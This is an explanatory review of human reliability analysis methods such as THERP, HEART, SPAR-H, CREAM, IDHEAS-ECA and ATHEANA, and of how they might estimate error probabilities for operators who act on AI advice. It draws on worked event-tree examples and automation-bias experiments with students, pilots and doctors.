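# Human reliability analysis for operators who act on AI advice

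## How does human reliability analysis put a number on human error?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people can make in a task and estimating their probability. It grew out of work on nuclear weapons assembly and nuclear power plants, and analysts now also use it in aviation, rail, healthcare and the chemical industry. Its main product is the human error probability (HEP), the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. If technicians set a valve wrongly 3 times in 1,000 attempts, the HEP for that task is 0.003.

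Most human reliability analysis (HRA) methods were developed when operators worked from instruments and written procedures. Many operators now also get advice from an algorithm that reads the same data, and it may mark a suspicious area on a mammogram or suggest the cause of a plant fault. Whether HRA can give credible error probabilities for operators who act on this advice depends first on how it estimates them in general.

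### Human failure events in a risk model

Analysts need these figures for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment, which combines equipment failures and human errors into accident frequencies. A PRA for a nuclear plant starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of the water supply that normally carries heat away from the reactor. An event tree branches at each safety function that could stop the accident, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along the path. Analysts calculate the branch probabilities with fault trees, which break the failure of a safety function down into its causes and join the causes with AND and OR gates.

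A human failure event is a human error that this model includes as a separate event, alongside failed pumps and stuck valves. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works through an example in the document for its current method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022): operators fail to start "feed and bleed" cooling. In this emergency measure, operators pump water into the reactor's cooling system and let steam out through relief valves. In a fault tree, an OR gate would join the operators' error with failures of the pumps and valves, since any one of them would prevent this cooling.

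Suppose, for illustration, that the normal water supply fails once in ten years, the backup supply fails one time in 1,000, and the operators fail to start feed and bleed one time in 100, which is a human error probability (HEP) of 0.01. Ignoring hardware faults in feed and bleed, the sequence has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million per year. With an HEP of 0.1, the frequency is ten times higher, and the plant may need a design change. Without an HEP, the analyst would have to assume that the operators either always succeed or always fail.

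Human failure events can also start an accident or come before it, as when a technician leaves a valve closed after maintenance. A full PRA contains a great many of these events, so analysts often screen them first. They give each event a deliberately high probability, drop those that still hardly change the accident frequency, and apply the detailed methods to the rest.

Analysts can rarely estimate the probability of error in an emergency action by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities. A crew may go a whole career without needing feed and bleed, for example, so there is no record of opportunities. The methods therefore calculate the probability from components for which figures exist.

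### Adding up task steps: THERP

The oldest method still in wide use is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed at Sandia National Laboratories. Swain brought it to nuclear power in the 1975 reactor safety study. Its definitive version is Sandia's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

A THERP analyst breaks the task into small steps, looks up an HEP for each step in tables, and draws the steps as a tree that branches at each one into success or failure. A 1980 version of the tables gives 0.003 for selecting the wrong control from a group of identical labelled controls, and 0.01 for failing to recognise the incorrect status of an item in front of the operator. It gives 0.5 for turning a control in the wrong direction under stress when the design goes against what people expect.

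If a task consists of checking a status and then selecting a control, with human error probabilities (HEPs) of 0.01 and 0.003, and a failure at either step causes the task to fail, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.003), or about 0.013. The analyst then adjusts for performance-shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions such as time pressure or training that raise or lower the HEP. The analyst also adjusts for the chance that someone notices and corrects the error, and for dependence, the extent to which one failure makes another more or less likely than if the two were independent.

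An outsider can audit a THERP analysis value by value, which is a large part of the method's appeal to regulators. However, the analysis is labour-intensive, and users also complain that the Handbook offers too little guidance on how to model a scenario and how strong the effects of the PSFs are.

### Multiplying for bad conditions: HEART and SPAR-H

Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985, while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, as something quicker. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal HEP, and then picks whichever of 38 error-producing conditions apply. These conditions are HEART's version of PSFs. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of that maximum is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. With E for a condition's multiplier and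 p for the judged proportion, the formula is:

HEP = nominal HEP × the product, over all conditions, of [(E − 1) × p + 1]

Any result above 1 counts as 1.

For example, the nominal HEP is 0.003 for an operator who restores a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. A shortage of time multiplies the HEP by 11 at full effect. If the analyst judges that 0.4 of the full effect is present, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the HEP is 0.003 × 5 = 0.015.

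Everything in this example except the 0.4 comes from HEART's tables. A colleague who judged the proportion at 0.2 would get an error probability of 0.009, and one who judged it at 0.8 would get 0.027, three times as much. When several conditions apply, such differences multiply. The choice of conditions also matters because their maximum effects differ greatly. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) puts the maximum multiplier at about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task and about 1.2 for ill health.

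Idaho National Laboratory built the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1990s. It uses two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) and 0.001 for action (carrying it out). If a task involves both, the analyst calculates the two probabilities separately and adds them. Eight performance shaping factors (PSFs) adjust each probability: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst chooses a level for each PSF from a worksheet, which gives the multiplier for that level.

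Suppose a crew must diagnose a fault with barely adequate time (a multiplier of 10), under high stress (2), in a moderately complex situation (2). The composite multiplier is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, and plain multiplication gives 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. Worse conditions would soon push the product above 1, which no probability can be. With three or more negative PSFs the analyst therefore applies a correction:

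HEP = (nominal HEP × composite) ÷ (nominal HEP × (composite − 1) + 1)

Here that is 0.4 ÷ (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.4 ÷ 1.39, or about 0.29.

The correction keeps the result below 1, but it can also cancel the effect of added difficulty. Barely adequate time and extreme stress (a multiplier of 5) are two negative factors and give an HEP of 0.5. Moderate complexity adds a third negative factor and doubles the composite multiplier to 100, but the correction now applies and the HEP is still 0.5. This effect comes from the formula and has no basis in psychology, which is a reason to read SPAR-H results at the high end as rough indications.

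### Judging the degree of control: CREAM

Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), from 1998, considers the situation before the task steps. Hollnagel argued that conditions determine how much control people have over their actions, and that reliability follows from that control. In the basic version, the analyst rates whether each of nine common performance conditions, such as the available time and the number of simultaneous goals, improves reliability, reduces it or makes no difference. The analyst then uses the number of improving and reducing conditions to choose one of four control modes, each of which has a range of error probabilities.

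| Control mode | How the person chooses the next action | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Looks ahead and weighs wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | Follows a known procedure or rule | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | Reacts to whatever stands out | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Acts almost at random, as in panic | 0.1 to 1 |

The ranges overlap, and the strategic one spans a factor of 2,000. This width reflects real uncertainty, but it limits the ranges' use in a PRA, which needs a value for each event. An extended version of CREAM provides that value. The analyst identifies the most likely kind of cognitive failure, takes a nominal probability for it, and weights that probability by the same nine conditions.

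### Cognitive functions and a separate clock: IDHEAS-ECA

By 2006 the NRC had so many HRA methods that its commissioners directed an advisory committee to work towards a single model, or at least guidance on when to use each. The result was the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). Its psychological foundation is the NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), a literature review for which a team went through thousands of papers and reports on how people perceive, decide and act. IDHEAS-ECA is the version for everyday use.

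Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, describe any human task in terms of five macrocognitive functions:

- detection, or noticing cues and gathering information
- understanding, or fitting the information together into a picture of the situation
- decisionmaking, which includes planning and weighing options
- action execution
- interteam coordination

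Failure of any one of these functions is a cognitive failure mode. The analyst describes the scenario, identifies the critical tasks (those whose failure makes the whole human action fail), and decides which functions each critical task requires. A task that consists only of carrying out an order might require only action execution.

Each failure mode then gets its own probability. Three of the method's 20 performance-influencing factors, another name for PSFs, set the base value: how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the scenario is, and how complex the task is. The other 17, such as training, staffing and display design, have weights that adjust the base value. The method adds these weights, whereas HEART and SPAR-H multiply theirs. It multiplies the base value by 1 plus the sum of (weight − 1) over all the factors present, with further terms for interaction between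 factors and for recovery from errors. Weights of 10, 2 and 2 thus raise the base value by a factor of 12, whereas multiplying them would raise it by a factor of 40. The choice of formula alone can therefore change the estimate more than threefold, and how bad conditions actually combine is an empirical question.

Combining the failure modes of all critical tasks gives Pc, the probability that people fail although they had enough time. IDHEAS-ECA has a separate term, Pt, for the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The overall result is:

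HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

Suppose the time a crew needs for an action is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and exactly 30 minutes are available. The limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so Pt is about 0.023. If Pc is 0.01, the HEP is about 0.033, most of it from the chance of running out of time. If the available time is also uncertain, with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes, Pt rises to about 0.08 for the same crew.

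Xing and colleagues distinguish running out of time from time pressure. Pt covers a crew that does everything correctly but finishes too late, while an error such as misreading a gauge because of hurrying counts toward Pc. SPAR-H covers both with a single multiplier for available time.

### Where the values come from

All these methods take their figures from a mixture of old data, experiments and judgment, and the figures are less independent of one another than the number of methods suggests. THERP grew out of work by Swain's group at Sandia, which collected human performance data through the 1960s, mainly to support weapons assembly. SPAR-H's two nominal values were calibrated against existing HRA methods, and most of its multipliers trace back to THERP, so agreement between SPAR-H and THERP on a probability is weak evidence that either is right.

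HEART draws on published experiments. Bell and HEART's inventor, Williams, checked its multipliers against some 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources. They kept only studies with at least ten participants per condition, people representative of the working population, and usable counts of errors, which left 180 papers. They estimated a worst case for each condition from how the data clustered, using expert judgment to deal with outliers. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were fit for purpose, but a condition could be judged fit because no published evidence challenged it. Some of the evidence is thin. The multiplier for having more people present than the task needs rests on two early studies and a later one in which learner drivers failed their test 1.29 times as often when another person was in the car. The review raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures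 from 1.2 to 3 based on a few studies. Bell and Williams think it fairly certain that these conditions matter, and in roughly what order, but are much less certain how much each one matters.

The NRC has gone furthest in tying values to data. For IDHEAS-ECA, its staff took the human error data available in July 2019 from plant operations, simulators and the research literature, and fitted them to the method's failure modes and factors. They anchored the values in data from nuclear operations and used the other data to make adjustments. They filled gaps in the data with what Xing and colleagues call interpolation, reasoning and engineering judgment. An earlier IDHEAS method for nuclear plants at power, by Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), relied on a structured panel of experts for its probabilities.

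### Tests against known error rates

In the classic test, a 1997 study by Barry Kirwan and colleagues, thirty HRA practitioners estimated HEPs for thirty tasks whose true values only the researchers knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a method from the British nuclear industry. Each method's estimates correlated significantly with the true values, and no method clearly beat the others. About seven in ten estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Consistency was weaker, as users of the same method did not always reach the same figure. This accuracy is useful for ranking a plant's tasks by risk, but much less useful when a safety case depends on whether an HEP is 0.01 or 0.05.

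Kirwan's practitioners worked on tasks with known error rates, which excludes most emergencies. In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in simulated accidents, including a steam generator tube rupture. The organisers then compared the predictions with what fourteen crews did in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. Bell and Williams cite the study among those in which HEART's results broadly matched known data and yielded insights equal to those of more elaborate methods. But the study also found that estimates for the same human failure event could differ by more than a factor of ten between teams.

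Most methods in the international study were each used by only one team, so nobody could tell whether differences in the results came from the method or the analysts. A follow-up study in the United States therefore gave each method to more than one team. Teams using the same method still arrived at different probabilities, largely because they disagreed about which cues the crew would notice and which step of the procedure would cause trouble. Better tables do not resolve these disagreements, which arise before any arithmetic.

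A simulator study with fourteen crews is also too small to confirm an HEP of 0.001. Even if every crew succeeds at a task, the true failure probability could be as high as 0.19 at the usual 95% confidence level. Such a study can still show when a method underestimates the difficulty of a hard task.

One explicit aim of the NRC's 2017 method was to reduce the disagreement between analysts. But the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), the parent of IDHEAS-ECA, still lists two areas that need further research: the validation of its quantification model and the combined effect of several performance-influencing factors. The NRC later paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for the form that IDHEAS-ECA uses. The newest of these methods has the best-documented data, but HEART and THERP have a longer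 record of tests against real outcomes.

### Omission, commission and automation bias

HRA has long divided errors into omissions and commissions. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives Swain's definitions, in which an error of omission is the failure to perform a required action and an error of commission is an incorrect or unnecessary action. Researchers who study people working with automated aids use the same terms more narrowly, for errors that result from automation bias, the use of automated output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. In this research, an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. The same event can therefore be an omission under one definition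 and a commission under the other. Suppose an aid wrongly advises leaving a pump off, and the operator complies although a gauge in plain view shows that the plant needs it. Under Swain's definitions this is an omission, because the operator did not perform a required action, and a PRA would record it as a failure to start the pump. In automation research it is a commission error, and the cause lies as much in the advice as in the operator.

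## Can the existing methods represent an operator who is given AI advice?

When an operator acts on AI advice, errors can come from the algorithm or the operator. An event tree can separate these two sources by branching first on whether the advice is right and then on whether the operator follows it.

### The four branches

*PSA Integration*, a page in a 2026 set of online notes on AI in nuclear plants, describes such a tree. The operator succeeds by following correct advice or overriding wrong advice, and may fail by overriding correct advice or following wrong advice. Giving no advice when some is needed counts as wrong advice, and the operator follows it by doing nothing.

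Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the advice is wrong, and that operators follow 30% of the wrong advice and override 2% of the correct advice.

| Advice | Operator's response | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Success | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 |
| Right | Wrongly overrides it | Failure | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 |
| Wrong | Follows it | Failure | 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 |
| Wrong | Overrides it | Success, by assumption | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 |

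The overall failure probability is 0.034. If the same operators fail 5% of the time without the aid, the aid prevents about a third of their failures. But when the advice is wrong, they fail 30% of the time, which is six times their unaided rate if these cases are no harder than the rest. The 30% is a placeholder, and measured rates of following wrong advice differ between tasks.

A PRA needs the failure probability for a particular accident sequence, and the average can be misleading there. If the algorithm was trained on few examples of that accident and is wrong half the time, the failure probability is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16, more than three times the unaided value. With the other rates unchanged, the aid raises the failure probability if it is wrong more than about 11% of the time.

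The table also treats every override of wrong advice as a success, as the notes do. In practice, an operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one and may settle on another wrong one. Let *a* be the advice error rate, *f* the probability of following wrong advice, *w* the probability of a wrong override, and *e* the probability that an operator who rejects wrong advice fails anyway. Then:

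P(failure) = a × [f + (1 − f) × e] + (1 − a) × w

The example sets *e* to zero. If *e* equals the unaided rate of 0.05, the total rises only to about 0.036. But *e* could be higher, because a case that misleads an algorithm may also be hard for people, and the operator may have lost time on the wrong advice. If half of the operators who reject the wrong advice then fail, the total is about 0.052, slightly worse than the unaided rate.

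According to *PSA Integration*, AI reliability and automation bias dominate the uncertainty in the result, but in the example, wrong overrides cause more than half of the failures. Doubling the advice error rate raises the total to 0.048, doubling the rate of following wrong advice raises it to 0.049, and doubling the wrong override rate raises it to 0.053. The notes recommend using pessimistic values for AI reliability and automation bias while data are missing, to see whether the aid still helps. This is a sensible screening test, but it also needs a pessimistic value for wrong overrides.

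*Report 5* in the same notes, which summarizes a longer study of HRA methods, lists the correctness of the recommendation both as a branch in the event tree and as a new PSF. An analyst who used both would count the same AI error twice. The AI's track record could reasonably be a PSF, however, because it can change how readily operators follow the advice.

### One wrong diagnosis in six methods

The tree needs a probability that operators follow wrong advice, and the analyst would look for it in an existing method. Suppose that the water level in a tank falls because a pipe leaks, but an AI aid blames a faulty sensor. A second gauge in plain view also shows the fall. The crew accepts the aid's explanation and does nothing about the leak. An analyst could defend any of these entries as the closest match:

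| Method | Closest existing entry | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | Failing to recognise the incorrect status of an item in front of the operator | 0.01 |
| HEART | Restoring a system by procedure, without independent checking | 0.009 |
| HEART | Complex task that needs comprehension and skill, without independent checking | 0.48 |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis with a misleading interface | 0.5 |
| CREAM, extended version | Faulty diagnosis | 0.2 |
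| IDHEAS-ECA | Conflicting or misleading key information | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| ATHEANA | No table entry; experts judge each scenario | none |

The values differ by a factor of more than fifty, mostly because each entry describes a somewhat different situation and none describes advice.

An analyst can add a step to THERP in which the operator compares the advice with the second gauge. But the 0.01 applies to an operator who looks at the gauge, and one with automation bias may not look, because the aid has already supplied an answer. For diagnosis as a whole, Swain's Handbook ties the probability of failure to the time available after the alarm, so a crew with 30 minutes would get the same value whether the advice was right or wrong.

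In HEART, the result depends on what the crew still has to do after receiving the advice. If the aid supplies the diagnosis, the crew arguably only has to follow a procedure, with a nominal HEP of 0.003. If the crew is still responsible for the diagnosis, the task is a complex one, with a nominal HEP of 0.16. A lack of independent checking triples either figure. HEART also has an error-producing condition for unreliable instruments, but it applies only when they are unreliable enough for the operator to notice, so it does not cover a crew that trusts a wrong aid.

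SPAR-H has a more obvious place for the aid because its ergonomics factor covers the adequacy of computer software, as Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) point out in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. A misleading interface multiplies the nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis by 50, while a good one halves it to 0.005. An analyst would probably rate an aid that is right 95% of the time as "good", and would then use 0.005 even for the cases in which it misleads the crew. To avoid this, the analyst has to split the event in two and rate the interface separately for right and wrong advice. According to *Report 5*, SPAR-H's rules for dependence cannot represent a three-way relation between an earlier action, the AI's recommendation and the operator's response.

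CREAM comes closest to mentioning the aid explicitly, because one of Hollnagel's nine conditions covers operational support, including decision aids. But the analyst still rates the quality of the support as a whole. A usually reliable aid counts as an improving condition and can move the crew into a better control mode, which lowers the range of error probabilities for every case. In the extended version, the nominal probability of a faulty diagnosis is 0.2 whether the crew reached the diagnosis unaided or took it from a machine.

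IDHEAS-ECA has the most detailed entries. When key information is misleading or inaccurate, the NRC gives a base probability of 0.3 for a failure of understanding and 0.3 for a failure of decisionmaking. If the task requires both, the combined probability of failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. But in the tank example, both gauges are correct and only the interpretation is wrong, so the analyst could instead choose "conflicts in key information", at 0.05, or the entry for conflicting cues under task complexity, at 0.1.

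The weights that adjust these values cause similar trouble. When data may be misleading and the procedure does not tell the crew to seek confirmation, the weight is 30. Multiplying even the lowest possible base value, 0.05, by 30 gives 1.5, which means certain failure. A system whose behaviour is hard to predict has a weight of only 2, and the lack of an independent reviewer has a weight of 1.1. The NRC uses 1.1 as a placeholder when studies show that a condition is harmful but provide no figures. If a plant replaced its second reviewer with an AI aid, the estimate would therefore rise by only 10%.

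### Is the AI a team member?

The 2026 notes recommend IDHEAS-ECA for a different reason. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* calls it the most natural method to extend because its "teamwork" function already models interaction within a crew. The notes' page on *IDHEAS-ECA* proposes treating the AI as a team member that the operator interacts with at every stage.

But the method has no such function. Its fifth function is interteam coordination, which the NRC describes as "performed by multiple groups or teams", such as a control room and a technical support centre. Interaction within one crew falls under the other four functions, which either an individual or a team can perform, and under a separate factor for teamwork and organisation. The word "teamwork" may come from the literature review behind the method, where the NRC uses it for the fifth function. The notes also attribute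 IDHEAS-ECA to the wrong NRC report, the one on the 2017 method for plants at power.

Suppose an analyst made this mistake by treating the AI as a separate team and putting the wrong diagnosis under interteam coordination. The base values for that function depend on how complex the communication is and how clear the chain of command is, and the tables mark the reliability of the information as not applicable. A clear, simple and wrong message from the AI would therefore get the minimum base value of 0.001, compared with 0.3 for misleading information under the understanding function.

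The notes place automation bias under decisionmaking, so even their own scheme does not need a teamwork function for this event. Their better argument is that IDHEAS-ECA separates errors in a person's thinking from the conditions that make them likely. SPAR-H mixes the two and gives analysts less guidance on where to add AI advice.

### Looking for the misleading situation: ATHEANA

Analysts using A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which the NRC published in revised form in 2000, start by looking for situations that mislead people. These error-forcing contexts are combinations of plant conditions and PSFs that make a particular unsafe action likely. To calculate the probability of a human failure event, the analysts multiply the probability of each context by the probability of the unsafe action in that context, then add the results.

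This has the same form as the wrong-advice half of the event tree. The wrong recommendation is part of the context and has probability 0.05 in the earlier example. The crew follows it with probability 0.30, so the product is again 0.015. No other method in the comparison was built with this structure.

ATHEANA also helps analysts find actions that a risk model would otherwise leave out. Analysts generally define human failure events as omissions in Swain's sense, such as failing to start a pump. If an aid wrongly recommends shutting off a healthy pump and the crew complies, the model may have no event for that action. In its 2020 guidance, which draws on ATHEANA, the NRC tells analysts to look for actions that directly disable a system the scenario requires and that have a rational justification. One common case is that people cannot fully evaluate the consequences of their decisions. Wrong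 advice with a plausible reason can provide such a justification, so an analyst could check which of an aid's possible recommendations would disable something the plant needs.

However, ATHEANA relies on experts to estimate the probability that people take the unsafe action. Experts who have never watched a crew use the aid have little basis for choosing 0.30 over 0.03. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* suggests using ATHEANA to find dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to analyse how people fail in them, and SPAR-H to calculate the HEP. Starting with ATHEANA makes sense, but the final switch to SPAR-H is harder to justify because IDHEAS-ECA already produces an HEP and, according to the notes, SPAR-H cannot represent the relation between advice and response.

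### New factors or the existing ones?

Researchers disagree about how much of this needs replacing. Skogstad and colleagues say an analyst could fit AI into the existing factors by treating it as part of the interface, a source of task complexity, or something operators need training for. If people came to regard AI as more like a person than like software, it could even go under teamwork. But nobody set the values of these factors with AI in mind, and analysts are unlikely to understand fully how a complex AI system affects the people who use it. Skogstad and colleagues think that, as long as analysts use conventional HRA, the ideal solution is to create new task types and factors for AI.

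In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), who works at the Halden project in Norway, is less convinced that AI changes the method. Bye accepts that digital controls and automation may have created failure modes that HRA has to include, but suspects that AI adds no others. Bye thinks HRA should focus on the human's role in relation to the technology, whatever kind of technology it is. Most modern methods start from the human, so analysts can keep using them.

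The tank example supports Bye on the kinds of failure, because a crew that accepts a wrong diagnosis has failed to notice, understand or decide well, and IDHEAS-ECA has a category for each. It supports Skogstad and colleagues on the values, because an analyst can use existing tables to defend any value from about 0.01 to 0.5. New factors would not narrow this range by themselves, since a multiplier for trust in AI is as arbitrary as the old ones until someone measures its effect.

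If only the human's role matters, as Bye argues, analysts could apply error rates from decades of research on alarms and other automated aids to an AI that does the same job. This is plausible for a confined algorithm that gives the same output for the same input. It is less certain for a large language model, which, unlike an alarm, can give a wrong answer with a fluent explanation of why it is right. Bye treats confined algorithms and language models differently, mainly because language models are harder to validate. That reason concerns the advice error rate and leaves open whether operators also follow wrong advice more often when it comes with reasons.

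Both papers warn about operators who mostly monitor. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after a long period without acting, and whether their skills will decline. Skogstad and colleagues describe a drift in which operators formally remain in charge but rely on the AI so much that they no longer notice when they should take over. They think analysts could easily be too optimistic about such operators. A single HEP cannot represent this drift, because the probability of a successful override falls over months or years while the task description stays the same.

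### A crash in which the automation acted

In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri applied a human-centred method to a real conflict between a crew and its automation, the March 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The left sensor failed and read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never read above 15.3. MCAS used only the left sensor, so it repeatedly pushed the nose down.

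The method, Phoenix, has three layers. The analyst first draws a crew response tree, which branches wherever the crew can succeed or fail. Here the tree covered five tasks from the runaway stabiliser checklist: holding the control column, disengaging the autopilot, disengaging the autothrottle, switching off the electric trim and trimming by hand. Fault trees then link each failure to crew failure modes in gathering information, deciding or acting. Finally, a Bayesian network, which shows how causes change one another's probabilities, connects the failure modes to conditions such as stress and poor training.

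Jafarli and Al-Douri identified 13 occurrences of seven failure modes, including some that could have happened but did not. Nine were in the action phase, three in decisions and one in gathering information. The network raised the probability of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008 because of high stress and degraded attention. Trimming by hand had the highest failure probability of the five tasks. Holding the column and switching off the trim had the lowest, which they consider reasonable because the crew succeeded at both.

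The match is weak evidence for the method because the analysts already knew how the flight had ended when they chose the conditions. The base probabilities and multipliers also came from earlier HRA work, not from counts of pilot errors.

Jafarli and Al-Douri present the MCAS case as a step towards analysing how humans and AI work together, but it is further from AI advice than this suggests. MCAS was a conventional control function that moved the stabiliser itself and gave the pilots no advice to follow or override. The pilots had to recognise what the aircraft was doing and stop it, which is a different task from judging a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

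The analysis also assumes that the automation has failed and calculates probabilities only for the crew. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave it to future work to define the failure modes of AI systems, estimate their probability and combine them with HRA. That work has to be done before the method can represent an operator who acts on advice. The crew response tree would need an opening branch for wrong advice, and the crew's failure probabilities would have to depend on whether the advice was wrong.

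## How often do people miss what the AI misses, or follow it when it is wrong?

Existing HRA tables have no value for the probability that an operator follows wrong advice. Researchers have measured it since the 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and doctors, by deliberately making an aid fail and recording how people respond.

### From an experiment to an error probability

An aid can mislead people only on trials where its advice is wrong or missing, so only those trials count as opportunities for error. Suppose an aid fails on 12 of 100 trials and a participant also errs on 6 of those 12. The HEP given wrong advice is 6/12, or 0.5. Dividing by all 100 trials gives 0.06, which already includes the advice error rate, so an analyst who put 0.06 into the wrong-advice branch of an event tree would multiply by that rate twice.

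Some of those six errors might have happened without the aid, because the cases were hard. The experiment therefore also needs people who handle the same cases unaided. In the event tree, the probability of failure given wrong advice is *f* + (1 − *f*) × *e*, where *f* is the probability of following the advice and *e* the probability of failing after rejecting it. If people who reject the advice do about as well as people who never saw any, the unaided failure rate can stand in for *e*, and:

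f = (failure rate with wrong advice − unaided failure rate) ÷ (1 − unaided failure rate)

If 60% of people fail with wrong advice and 50% fail unaided, *f* is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.2. Without the unaided control group, an analyst might enter 0.6.

A complete study design compares correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe for nine scenarios under these three conditions. The condition with correct advice shows how often people fail even when the aid is right.

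Other researchers have each participant decide twice, before and after seeing the advice. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) used this design with a simulated Mars landing. The computer judged the trajectory correctly in every scenario for one set of 90 online participants, and in 60% of scenarios for another. Each person's first decision serves as the control, but people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to drop it.

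### Students watching gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

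In *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for the published paper. For omission errors, *f* is (0.41 − 0.03) ÷ 0.97, or about 0.39. There is no unaided rate for commission errors, because students without the aid received no directives.

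Students varied widely around the 65% average. One followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. Because the errors cluster by student, the data contain less information than the same number of independent trials. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the spread between students, is about 56% to 74%.

The 3% is also too low to serve as an HEP for the whole task. A human failure event usually covers both failing to act and acting wrongly, but Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, only correct responses counted, and students without the aid failed 18% of the time.

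Despite these errors, the aid helped overall. Students who had it failed on 6% of the 88 events it handled correctly. Over all 100 events, they failed 11.3% of the time, compared with 16.3% for students without it. If their responses to right, wrong and missing advice stayed the same, the aid would stop helping once it failed on roughly 23% of events. In practice, people would probably rely on it less if it failed that often.

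In a second experiment with the same task, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. On average, they missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong directives. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either rate.

### Pilots and a fire that did not exist

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have screens in place of most dials. During simulated flights, the alert display showed a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave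 the engine running.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that some pilots also "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present, and used them to justify the shutdown.

Reviews disagree on the rates. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, lists 55% omission errors and no commission errors for a 1997 aviation study by Mosier's group. The absence of commission errors is hard to reconcile with pilots who shut down a healthy engine and then explained why, so the high figure for the false alert is better supported.

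These results matter for HRA methods that rely on expert judgment. An analyst who asked these pilots what they would do might have set *f* close to 0, although their behaviour implied a value close to 1. But this rate comes from a single event, a fire alert, which pilots have strong reasons to obey, so it may not apply to other events.

Aviation Today also describes a study by other researchers that had a comparison group. In it, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. If the shutdowns were errors, as the magazine implies, *f* was about 0.67.

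### Doctors who changed a correct answer

Medical researchers often count "negative consultations", in which a doctor has the correct answer, sees the advice and changes to a wrong one. Goddard found four studies that reported how often this happened, in 6%, 7%, 8% and 11% of cases. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper for risk analysts, cites the 6% to 11% range as the result of controlled studies, but Goddard says that none of the four controlled for this effect.

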